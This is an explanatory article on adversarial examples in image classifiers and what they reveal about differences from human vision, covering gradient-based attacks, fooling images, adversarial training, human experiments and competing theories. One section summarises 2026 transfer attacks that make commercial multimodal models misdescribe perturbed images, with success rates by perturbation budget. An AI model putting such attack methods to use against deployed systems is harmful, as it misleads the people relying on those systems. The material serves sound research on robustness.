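# Adversarial examples as tests of how neural network classifiers differ from human vision

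## What an adversarial example is, and how people are tested on one

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered or built so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. The change to a photograph is often so slight that a person comparing the two versions sees no difference, yet the classifier's label switches, for example from "panda" to "gibbon". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, when deep neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple computing units, had just begun to win image-recognition contests.

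Engineers mostly study such images as a security problem, while vision scientists use them to compare networks with people. Networks now equal or exceed people on standard tests of object recognition, and some researchers regard them as the best available models of the human visual system. An image that a network gets wrong and a person gets right may therefore reveal a difference between the network and human vision. Researchers disagree about how to interpret these errors. Some conclude that networks and people recognise objects by different means. Others hold that the alterations exploit patterns that do predict the label in photographs but that people do not use. Still others find that people respond to the same alterations, but much more weakly. Judging between these views requires knowing how an attacker computes an alteration and how an experimenter measures its effect on people.

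### From pixel values to a class

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, or 150,528 values in all. The network passes these values through successive layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions to produce one score for each class. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, giving positive numbers that add up to one. Researchers treat these as class probabilities, and the class with the highest probability is the network's prediction.

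Training sets the weights in those sums. A loss function, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label, is large when the network is wrong. The training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, which is how much the loss would rise or fall for a tiny change in each weight, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

An attacker applies this calculation to the picture, keeping the weights fixed and computing the gradient for the pixel values. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) explain in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that making one pixel slightly redder shifts the output probabilities slightly. The gradient gives the direction of that shift for every pixel at once. The attacker changes all the pixel values slightly in the direction that increases the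 loss, recomputes the gradient, and repeats until the prediction changes.

Write x for the original image, x′ for the altered one and ŷ for the predicted class. In the notation of Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), whose *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* surveys the field, x′ is an adversarial example if

d(x′, x) < ε and ŷ(x′) ≠ ŷ(x).

Here d is a distance, and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The perturbation is the difference δ = x′ − x, and a norm measures its size. The maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single value. The Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, add the requirement that the network classifies the original correctly, and they point out that the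 definition depends on ε being small. With no limit, an attacker could replace a picture of bananas with a picture of a crocodile, and the answer "crocodile" would not be a mistake.

The condition for an adversarial example doesn't involve a human observer, so an experimenter has to check or assume that people still see the original object. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, count an answer as a mistake when it differs from the label that people gave the unaltered picture. They assume that a small perturbation doesn't change the true class, and researchers still disagree about how far that assumption holds.

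### The finding of 2013 and the one-step attack

Szegedy and colleagues set up the search as an optimisation problem. They chose a wrong label t and looked for the smallest change r that would produce it, minimising

c‖r‖₂ + L(x + r, t)

while keeping every pixel value within its legal range. L is the loss for the wrong label, and the constant c sets the price of a large perturbation. The search runs again with different values of c until it finds a small r that works. One of their victims was AlexNet, the network that had won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. After the attack it labelled a school bus, and a range of other subjects, as an ostrich. The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in which an ordinary image file stores brightness.

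Random noise causes far fewer errors. Szegedy and colleagues added so much of it to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and the network still classified about half of them correctly. It classified none of the adversarial digits correctly, though these looked far cleaner. Many of the perturbations that the researchers computed for one network also caused errors in another network with a different design or entirely separate training images. This is called transfer, and it is hard to explain if the weaknesses are just accidents of each individual network.

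Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the weakness to the way many small terms add up in a sum. If a unit computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m, then raising each value by ε where its weight is positive and lowering it by ε where its weight is negative increases the sum by ε × m × n. No value changes by more than ε, but the effect on the sum grows with n. For an image of 150,528 values and a change of one step in 255, the sum increases as much as if about 590 values had each changed by their full range in the direction that raises the sum. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equally large, the typical effect of random changes is smaller by a factor of about 388, the square root of n.

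Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that their usual components behave almost linearly, because designers choose components that are easy to train. If so, a single step along the gradient should be enough, and they proposed

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The symbol θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label, and ∇ₓL for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so every pixel value moves by exactly ε, up or down. The best-known demonstration of this method used GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, and an ε of 0.007 in the network's own units, about the smallest brightness step of an 8-bit image. After this faint pattern was added to a photograph of a panda, the network classified it as a gibbon with high confidence. A test on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits,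 used a much larger ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. People can still read the altered digits easily because the originals are nearly black and white. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The one-step method is built for speed, and Carlini and Wagner (2016) note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that it is not meant to find the smallest perturbation. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps. After each step, it measures the total change and, if that exceeds the budget, moves the image to the nearest point within the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran this attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses were similar. They took this to suggest that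 no other gradient-based attack would do much better. But a failed attack never proves that an image has no adversarial neighbour. Wiyatno and colleagues report that attackers soon broke several defences accepted at one 2018 conference, because those defences had only hidden the useful gradient.

### Targets, access and fooling images

An attack is untargeted if any wrong answer counts as success, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the correct label in the formula with the desired one and steps towards a lower loss instead of a higher one. An untargeted attack can succeed by causing an error that many people would make on the unaltered image, such as confusing a Siberian husky with an Alaskan malamute, which are separate classes in ImageNet. Targeted attacks are also more useful for comparisons with people. If a perturbation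 aimed at "cat" makes observers answer "cat" more often, and not just answer wrongly more often, then a general loss of picture quality cannot fully explain the effect.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the network, including its weights, and can compute gradients exactly. Without that access, the attacker can compute a perturbation on a different network and rely on it transferring to the target. A perturbation designed to fool several networks at once is more likely to transfer.

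Fooling images show no recognisable object, but a network classifies them with high confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, built such images rather than altering recognisable pictures. They mainly used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best image so far for every class, mutates one at random, and runs the result through the network. The new image replaces the stored one for any class in which it scores higher. In one version each pixel mutated independently, and the images looked like television static. In another, a small auxiliary network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. They also made some images by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the image to raise the network's probability for the chosen class.

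Fewer than 50 generations of evolution produced meaningless images that a network trained on digits classified with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although it reached at least 99% for 45 classes. With the patterned images, the median was 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Many of these images contained a feature of the class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball", and a second network classified some of them just as confidently. Nguyen and colleagues inferred that evolution needs to produce only the features that distinguish a class from the others, not a whole object.

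A fooling image is a different kind of evidence from a perturbed photograph. The network was trained to distinguish objects from one another, not from patterns, and its possible outputs don't include "none of these". A person looking at the same image would normally decline to name anything, though whether people can guess the network's label when asked is a separate question.

### Training against perturbations

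Adversarial training is the main defence. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early form, in which half the training loss came from ordinary images and half from images perturbed with the one-step method. The error rate on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained instead on digits with random noise of the same maximum size still misclassified between 86% and 91% of the adversarial ones.

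Mądry and colleagues gave the idea its standard form, a minimisation over a maximisation:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner part is the attack, which searches for the perturbation within the budget that most increases the loss for each image x with label y. The outer part is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights θ to minimize the expectation E, the average of these worst-case losses over the data. In practice, the algorithm attacks a batch of images with a few steps of projected gradient descent, updates the weights on the perturbed batch, and then repeats the attack with new perturbations, because the old ones were based on the previous weights.

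A network trained this way is called a robust network, and one trained only on ordinary images is called a standard network. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried within the budget. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the network of Mądry and colleagues reached 46% against white-box attacks and 64% against transferred perturbations. Robust accuracy has since improved, even on much harder images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compared four high-performing robust networks on ImageNet. The best of them classified 79.7% of unaltered images correctly, and 62.3% under a standard battery of attacks that changed each value by at most 4/255. The training objective covers only perturbations within its budget, so a claim that a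 network is robust needs to specify the kind and size of perturbation.

### Comparing budgets

Experimenters state budgets in different norms, so comparing the numbers directly can mislead. If all n values change by the same amount a, the Euclidean length of the perturbation is a × √n. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. With values scaled from 0 to 1, a change of 4/255 everywhere has a length of 0.0157 × 388, or about 6. A length of 30 spread evenly is a change of 30/388, or 0.077, per value, which is about 20 of the 255 levels.

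Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used that budget of 30 in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They estimated that human recognition withstands random perturbations up to this length, and they measured a typical distance of about 130 between two ImageNet photographs. The table lists the length each budget would have on an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Budget | Levels of 255 per value, if even | Euclidean length | Where it occurs |
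|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm, 1/255 | 1 | 1.5 | Roughly the panda of Goodfellow and colleagues |
| Euclidean norm, 3 | 2 | 3 | Adversarial training in Gaziv and colleagues |
| Maximum norm, 4/255 | 4 | 6 | Robust networks in Reznik and colleagues |
| Maximum norm, 16/255 | 16 | 24 | Largest change in the paired images of Veerabadran and colleagues |
| Euclidean norm, 30 | 20 | 30 | Human tests in Gaziv and colleagues |
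| Maximum norm, 32/255 | 32 | 49 | Brief displays in Elsayed and colleagues |

The conversion assumes that the change is spread evenly across the image, but a Euclidean limit does not require this. A perturbation of length 30 can also change 900 values across their whole range and leave the rest untouched, which is enough to turn a black square 17 pixels on a side white. Under a maximum-norm limit of 20/255, no value can change that much. Two perturbations of equal Euclidean length can therefore look very different, and an attack can concentrate its changes where they reshape the picture most.

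### Testing people

None of these attacks works directly on a person. Experimenters cannot get gradients from human vision, and Wichmann and Geirhos add that people's answers vary from one occasion to the next and depend on what came before, so an experimenter cannot show someone a slightly altered image thousands of times and track how the response changes. The only practical method is transfer, which means computing the perturbation on networks and then showing the result to people. A null result is therefore weak evidence, because people might be vulnerable to perturbations that existing networks cannot help find. To make transfer more likely, Elsayed and colleagues attacked ten networks together and put a layer in front of each that blurs the outer parts of the image, as the retina does.

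Researchers can test people by asking whether they notice a perturbation. In a survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged whether images had undergone a perturbation of up to 8/255. But a person may notice a faint pattern in a picture of a dog and still see a dog. To test recognition, most experimenters use a forced-choice task, in which participants must pick one of the answers offered.

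People who can look at a clear photograph for as long as they like make almost no errors, so any effect of a perturbation would be hard to detect. Elsayed and colleagues therefore showed each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns of 20 milliseconds each, which served as masks to cut short further processing of the image. The brief display also limits feedback between brain areas, a kind of processing that most of the networks in such comparisons lack. The 38 participants then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

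Any added pattern degrades a picture, so a fall in accuracy on perturbed images would by itself be weak evidence that the adversarial pattern in particular misled people. As a control, the researchers flipped the same perturbation upside down before adding it to the image. The flipped version has the same size and texture but no longer lines up with the image, and it changed the predictions of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. In another condition, neither of the available answers was correct. A participant might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to answer "cat" or "dog". If the perturbation had no effect, participants would choose the two answers equally often.

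Veerabadran and colleagues had doubts about brief displays with large perturbations, because a change of 32 levels might hide the part of the picture that distinguishes a cat from a dog, and the upside-down control would not detect this. In later experiments they showed people two versions of one photograph side by side, with no time limit and changes of 2 to 16 levels, and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. Both versions come from the same photograph, so its real subject gives no reason to choose either. The task measures which way people's judgements lean, so it cannot show that anyone mistakes the object for something else.

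Gaziv and colleagues showed each image for 200 milliseconds without a mask, then asked participants to choose among nine animal categories. They mixed in blue circles and triangles to measure how often each participant answered without paying attention, and corrected the results for this. A white-box attack tailors the perturbation to a network's own weights, which can't be done for a person, so they compared the human answers with those of a second network of the same design, trained from a different random start.

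The number of options sets the chance level, the score that guessing would earn, which is 50% with two options and about 11% with nine. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, discuss a case with 48 labels where people matched the network about 10% of the time. That is five times the chance level of about 2%, but people still disagreed with the network on about nine images in ten. When a perturbation has destroyed most of the picture, lucky guesses can also be mistaken for recognition. To prevent this, the ten-way task described in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) has an extra "Cannot tell" button.

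A model's agreement with people also has an upper limit, called the noise ceiling, because people disagree with one another and no single model can match all of them. Reznik and colleagues had ten people choose between two labels for each of 1,008 synthetic images, after excluding four of 64 participants for careless answering. The majority choice of the other participants predicted an individual's choices with 85% to 87% accuracy. A score of 80% would therefore be close to the human standard on those images but poor on photographs that everyone labels alike.

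## The view that networks and people recognise objects differently

Some researchers take adversarial examples as evidence that networks and people recognise objects differently. They argue that any model of human vision should change its answer when an alteration changes what people see, and keep its answer when people still see the same object. Standard networks fail the second requirement on almost every photograph. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers under attack, includes a standard network that classifies 94.78% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but its accuracy falls to zero when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Networks fail the first requirement on fooling images, which they label confidently even though people no longer see any object in them. Model metamers, which are images built to produce nearly the same activity in a network as a given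 photograph, also test the first requirement.

From these failures the researchers infer that the two systems use different processes. The inference needs support, because different answers can also come from a difference in precision. A short-sighted person misreads signs that other people read easily, but still reads by the same method. Adversarial errors are harder to explain this way. A less precise version of human vision should confuse buses with lorries and do worse as noise increases. But random noise of the same size as an adversarial change does little harm to a network, and the wrong label is often unrelated to the picture, as when AlexNet labelled a school bus an ostrich.

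### What the argument implies for networks as models

The best-known statement of this view is *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), by Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, most of them psychologists. They write that adversarial images reveal "a profound difference" between human and network object recognition. Three of the group, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, had already tested people on such images in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* The group rejects the suggestion that adversarial errors are a network's equivalent of visual illusions, because human illusions are nothing like them. Adversarial training does not satisfy them either, because people resist the perturbations without it.

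Bowers and colleagues dispute the claim that deep networks are the best current models of human object recognition. That claim rests largely on evidence that networks predict people's errors and the activity of visual brain areas better than rival models do. Bowers and colleagues answer that a digital clock predicts the time on a mechanical clock perfectly, although the two share no mechanism. They also describe experiments in which networks predicted an object's category without recognising the object as people do. Malhotra and co-workers added a pixel, or a small cloud of pixels, to each training photograph, at a position that depended on the object's category. The networks learned to classify by the pixels and ignored the objects, even when a person could hardly see the single pixel.

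Dujmović and colleagues then compared a network of this kind with neurons in the visual cortex of macaques, using a standard measure of how well two systems agree on which pairs of images are similar. When the pixel patches were in suitable places, the network matched the neurons as well as networks trained on ImageNet did. A network can therefore score high on such a comparison even if it classifies images in a way that no animal does.

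Bowers and colleagues want models to face "severe" tests instead, meaning experiments that a wrong model would probably fail. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a discussion of their case on a philosophy of statistics site, states that data that agree with a claim are evidence for it only if the method could have shown the claim to be false. Tests with adversarial images can show this, but according to Bowers and colleagues, the behavioural tests in Brain-Score, a widely used ranking of networks by their similarity to the brain and to behaviour, included no adversarial images.

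Wichmann and Geirhos draw a milder conclusion. They separate tools, which help scientists to reach a result, from models, which embody a theory of the thing under study. They consider networks excellent tools, but only "promising—but not yet adequate" models of how people recognise objects. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) reply directly to Bowers and colleagues in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*. They accept that adversarial susceptibility is a real difference, but object to treating it as permanent. They argue that any such difference holds for networks at one point in time, and that nobody has shown that future designs or training data could not remove it. They add that the older psychological models avoid this kind of failure only because they cannot take a photograph as input.

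This reply does not refute the argument as it applies to the networks of the time. It shifts the dispute to the empirical questions of what causes the difference between networks and people and whether it is shrinking.

### Texture and shape

One proposed cause is that networks recognise objects by their surface texture, whereas people recognise them by their outlines. In 2019 Geirhos and co-workers published a set of pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. In the best-known example, which Bowers and colleagues reproduce, a cat's outline is filled with elephant skin. People call it a cat, but a network trained on ordinary photographs classified it as "elephant" with 63.9% confidence, and "cat" was not among its top three answers. Reliance on texture might also help explain adversarial errors, because a small change to every pixel can alter an object's fine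 texture without changing its outline.

Researchers soon found that different training images or a modified design could make networks rely more on shape. Bowers and colleagues doubt that this produced human-like shape perception, and cite two experiments. In one, Malhotra and co-workers taught people and networks to classify unfamiliar figures that they could tell apart either by shape or by another cue, such as the colour of one segment. People relied on shape and could not learn some of the other cues. The networks relied on the other cue, even after they had been trained to prefer shape and the researchers had frozen 49 of the 50 layers to preserve that preference.

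In the other experiment, Baker and co-workers showed networks silhouettes, which have no texture, and the networks recognised some of them. Making the contour jagged, which spoils local detail but keeps the overall form, reduced the networks' accuracy more than rearranging the parts did, while people show the opposite pattern.

The original finding about texture no longer holds for every network. In 2023, Wichmann and colleagues wrote that some networks were "shape-biased similar to humans", citing work on a vision transformer with 22 billion weights. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and can use information from every patch when processing each of the others, whereas the convolutional networks of the 2010s first process small neighbourhoods of the image and then combine the results over larger areas. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) also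 describes vision transformers as less dependent on texture than convolutional networks.

However, networks with a preference for shape still do not make the same errors as people. Xu and colleagues compared the errors that models and people made on photographs that had been blurred, filtered or otherwise distorted, without adversarial perturbation. They grouped the distortions by how much they lowered human accuracy, so that results for mild and severe distortions were not averaged together. Models trained on images together with text were the most consistently similar to people. Convolutional networks resembled people more than vision transformers did under moderate distortion, and less under severe distortion. No model agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with one another.

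It is also doubtful that texture fully explains adversarial errors. In their commentary, Wichmann and colleagues report human-like shape bias in some networks but still list adversarial susceptibility among the unsolved differences. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) tested an older measure that uses an image's texture to estimate how easy the image is to attack, and found that it had no predictive power for models that combine vision and language. This is only indirect evidence about what the models rely on, because it concerns which images are easy to attack.

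### A geometric version of the argument

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that networks and people recognise objects differently. They compare the number of images that a network would confidently assign to a class such as "cat" with the number that people would accept as cats. They do not examine which cues the network uses.

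An image with D values is a point in a space of D dimensions, with each coordinate between 0 and 1. For CIFAR-10, D is 32 × 32 × 3, or 3,072. The researchers define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all points to which the network gives that class a probability above a threshold, usually 0.9:

{ x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 }.

The researchers cannot list every member of this set, so they sample from it. Each sample starts as noise, with every value drawn at random between 0 and 1. Gradient ascent then raises the probability of "cat" until it passes the threshold. They collected up to a million samples for the CIFAR-10 networks.

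They then measure in how many directions the samples spread out. The covariance matrix of the samples has D eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_D, and each gives the variance along one of D perpendicular directions. The participation ratio combines them into an effective number of dimensions:

d = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

If samples vary equally in four directions, with eigenvalues 1, 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 4² / 4 = 4. With eigenvalues 10, 1, 1 and 1, it falls to 13² / 103, or about 1.6, because most of the variation lies along one direction. The table gives the ratios that Salvatore and colleagues found. CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, scores how well a picture matches a piece of text.

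| Network | Values per image | Photographs of one class | Network's set for one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 250 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | 10 to 11 | about 2,650 |
| Standard network, ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 |

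A second measure, which uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 dimensions for the standard CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for photographs. The researchers call the gap exponential because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. If each direction had ten distinguishable positions, ten dimensions would allow 10¹⁰ images and 3,060 dimensions would allow 10³⁰⁶⁰. On this account, nearly all the images that a standard network classifies as cats with high confidence look like static to a person.

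The size of the set matters for adversarial examples because a set that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every point. Salvatore and colleagues work this out for a simple case, a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in the space of images. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The 6 arises because the difference between two random values from 0 to 1 has a variance of 1/6. The first term counts the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, so nothing can reduce the distance along them. For CIFAR-10 it is about 510 when d is 10 and only 2 when d is 3,060. The second term is what remains if the ellipsoid is too small to reach the point along its own directions. In a simulation with radii chosen to resemble a standard network's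 set, the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50 as d rose to its maximum. Two random images are 512 apart on the same scale.

If this account is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets that lie farther from a random image. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The squared distance was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets and close to zero for the highest-dimensional. Samples from the sets usually looked like noise, except for some from the most robust networks. One network with a robust accuracy of 71.07% had participation ratios of 140 for "horse", 133 for "dog" and 80 for "deer", and its samples for these classes were recognisable animals. Another, with a robust accuracy of 43.21%, still had ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, and none of its samples were recognisable to a person.

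The test on CLIP measured the sets of images that matched ordinary descriptions, such as "a photo of a bedroom", and, as a control, the set that matched a string of random letters. The two kinds of set had practically the same dimension, so most of a set's size does not depend on the concept named in the text.

### Whether the two sets are measured alike

The human side of this comparison comes from a dataset's photographs of a class, not from measurements of people, whereas the network's side is meant to cover every image that the network would assign to the class. People also recognise cats in line drawings, cartoons, mosaics and badly corrupted pictures, few of which are in CIFAR-10, so the figure of 10 for the human side is probably too low. To find the matching human set, an experimenter would have to search from noise as well, but without gradients, which are not available for a human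 observer.

A rough calculation suggests that including noisy photographs would not close the gap. If people accept every photograph in a class with random noise added, and the noise contributes as much total variance as the photographs do, the sum of the eigenvalues doubles and the numerator of the participation ratio quadruples. The denominator, which is the sum of the squared eigenvalues, hardly changes, because the noise is spread over 3,072 directions and the squares of such small variances add up to little. The ratio rises from 10 to about 40, far below 3,060. The effect of including drawings and other kinds of picture is unknown.

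Another difficulty is that the sampling method makes the close relation between dimension and distance weaker support for the theory than it seems. The algorithm starts each sample from noise and stops as soon as the network is confident. If a standard network needs only a slight change to become confident, its samples are almost identical to the starting noise, which varies in every direction, so their participation ratio will be near 3,072. The dimension and the distance therefore partly measure the same fact, that a standard network's confident region lies a short step from almost anywhere. That fact is still striking, and it isn't confined to noise. When the researchers started from photographs instead, in a check on the class "truck", the distances were slightly shorter and closely tracked those from noise.

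The thresholds complicate the comparison further. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on CIFAR-10 photographs they classify correctly, so a threshold of 0.9 excludes most of those photographs from their sets. For CLIP, the researchers required a match score of 0.6, although real photographs score about 0.3 against a simple description and white noise scores about 0.25. These sets therefore contain images that the network scores higher than it typically scores real objects, which makes them weaker evidence of what it treats as a bedroom in ordinary use.

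The results from the 18 networks also do not show that reducing the dimension would make a network robust. Adversarial training may lower the dimension and raise robust accuracy independently. Training a network specifically to have low-dimensional sets would test the theory more directly, but none of the 18 was trained this way. These objections still leave a narrower claim in favour of divergence, which is that standard networks assign confident labels to enormous numbers of images in which people see nothing, and even the most robust networks still do so, though less.

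### How wide the gap is now

Robust accuracy rose steadily for several years and then levelled off. On RobustBench, the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues correctly classifies 44.04% of CIFAR-10 test images under attacks with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255. The leading network in April 2026, which Bartoldson and co-workers had presented in 2024, was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. It classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under attack, so an attacker could still make it misclassify about one in five of the images it otherwise got right. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the top network on RobustBench classified 75.22% of unaltered images correctly and 42.66% under attack.

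Stronger attacks can still lower such scores. The second entry on the CIFAR-10 list scored 75.28% under the standard attacks, higher than the leader, but a different attack lowered its score to 73.10%. Progress on this test seems to have slowed. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks the network of Bartoldson and co-workers first, and *VanillaBench* (July 2026) found that all 98 robust networks on the list dated from 2018 to 2024.

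Small perturbations still mislead the large multimodal models of 2026, which accept images and text, answer in words, and are far more capable than these classifiers. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, perturbed photographs to make models describe a different, chosen picture. They computed the perturbations on publicly available networks and relied on transfer to the commercial models. They counted an attack as successful if a model's descriptions of the perturbed photograph and the chosen picture were close in meaning.

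Across six leading models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, the average success rate was 47.7% at a perturbation budget of 8/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 81.4% at 16/255. The perturbations also reduced average accuracy on a standard set of specific questions about pictures from 60.7% to 16.1%.

Longer reasoning did not reliably protect against the attacks. When Nie and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to high, the attacks' success rate rose from 64% to 70%. This is what one would expect if the error arises when the model encodes the image, since later reasoning would then start from the wrong content.

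Other tests in 2026 found errors that no attentive person would make. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described a perturbed image of a panda as a dog, and one of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports a more direct comparison, between a computer-generated portrait of a woman and a copy perturbed towards a portrait of a man. When shown the two side by side, Claude Opus 4.6 insisted that they were different people, citing their apparent genders.

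However, the perturbations that fool these models are sometimes meaningful to people. When Nie and colleagues amplified theirs, they saw contours and coherent structures related to the chosen picture, whereas several earlier methods had produced fragmented, irregular patterns. A budget of 16/255 is also the largest that Veerabadran and colleagues used in their side-by-side tests on people. The models' errors on these pictures are much larger than anything a person would report, but they may not come from information that only a machine can use.

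## The view that networks use real patterns that people do not use

A perturbation that looks like faint static to a person may still carry information about the class it points to. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain many faint patterns that predict the label, in new photographs as well as in the training set. A classifier learns these patterns because its training rewards only accuracy, which does not favor a tail or a pair of ears over any other pattern that predicts equally well. An attacker who changes the faint patterns and leaves the ears alone therefore changes real evidence, and the network's answer changes with it. The account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained separately on similar photographs will tend to find the same patterns.

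### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a problem with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number, scaled so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the whole dataset. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

E is the average over images x and their labels. The feature is robustly useful if some of the correlation survives the worst perturbation allowed:

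E[ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

Δ(x) is the set of perturbations within the budget, and "inf" is the lowest value an attacker can reach with them. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second even for γ = 0, so an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class on average.

Suppose an image consists of two numbers. The first, x₁, represents an outline that anyone can see. It is +1 or −1 and matches the label's sign in 90% of images. The second, x₂, represents a faint but reliable texture. It is +0.1 or −0.1 and matches the label's sign in 95% of images. The two cues' errors are independent. Scaled to a variance of 1, the features are f₁ = x₁ and f₂ = 10x₂. Their usefulness is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.8 and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so the faint cue is more useful.

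Suppose an attacker can change each number by up to 0.2. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that, for features that are weighted sums, the attack subtracts this maximum change multiplied by the feature's sensitivity to change. That leaves 0.8 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 for f₁, which is robust, and 0.9 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.1 for f₂, which is not.

Ordinary training favors a classifier that follows x₂, which is right on 95% of unaltered images. No other rule does better, because x₂ is right about twice as often as x₁ when the two disagree. But the attacker can give x₂ the wrong sign in every image, which reduces this classifier's accuracy to zero. A classifier that follows x₁ is right on 90% of images with or without the attack.

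### Learning from images with the wrong labels

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a standard network and used it to perturb every training photograph towards a new class. They then relabelled each photograph as that class. To a person, the pictures look mislabelled. For example, an obvious dog might be labelled "frog". They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

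One version assigned the new classes at random, so the visible objects gave no information about the labels. The other moved every class to the next one on the list, which made the visible objects misleading. All the dogs, for example, were labelled "frog", and a network that learned from what people see would get almost every test photograph wrong. The perturbations for CIFAR-10 had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, which, if spread evenly, changes each pixel value by about two of the 255 brightness levels. The ImageNet test used nine broad groups, such as dogs, birds and insects.

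| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ImageNet photographs, nine groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on either test. The toy case shows how a network can do better. If an image's label is +1, the attacker lowers x₂ to −0.1, and the image gets the new label −1. In the new training set, x₂ always agrees with the label, while x₁ disagrees with it in 90% of images. A new classifier that learns to follow x₂ from this set will be right on 95% of ordinary images, even though a person would call every label it trained on wrong. One that learns to answer the opposite of x₁ will be right on only 10%.

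To test their explanation of transfer, Ilyas and colleagues also trained networks of five different designs on this training set, whose images they had perturbed using a single source network. The source network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images. This would be expected if learning from the images and being fooled by the adversarial examples both depend on sharing the source network's features.

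### Removing the non-robust features

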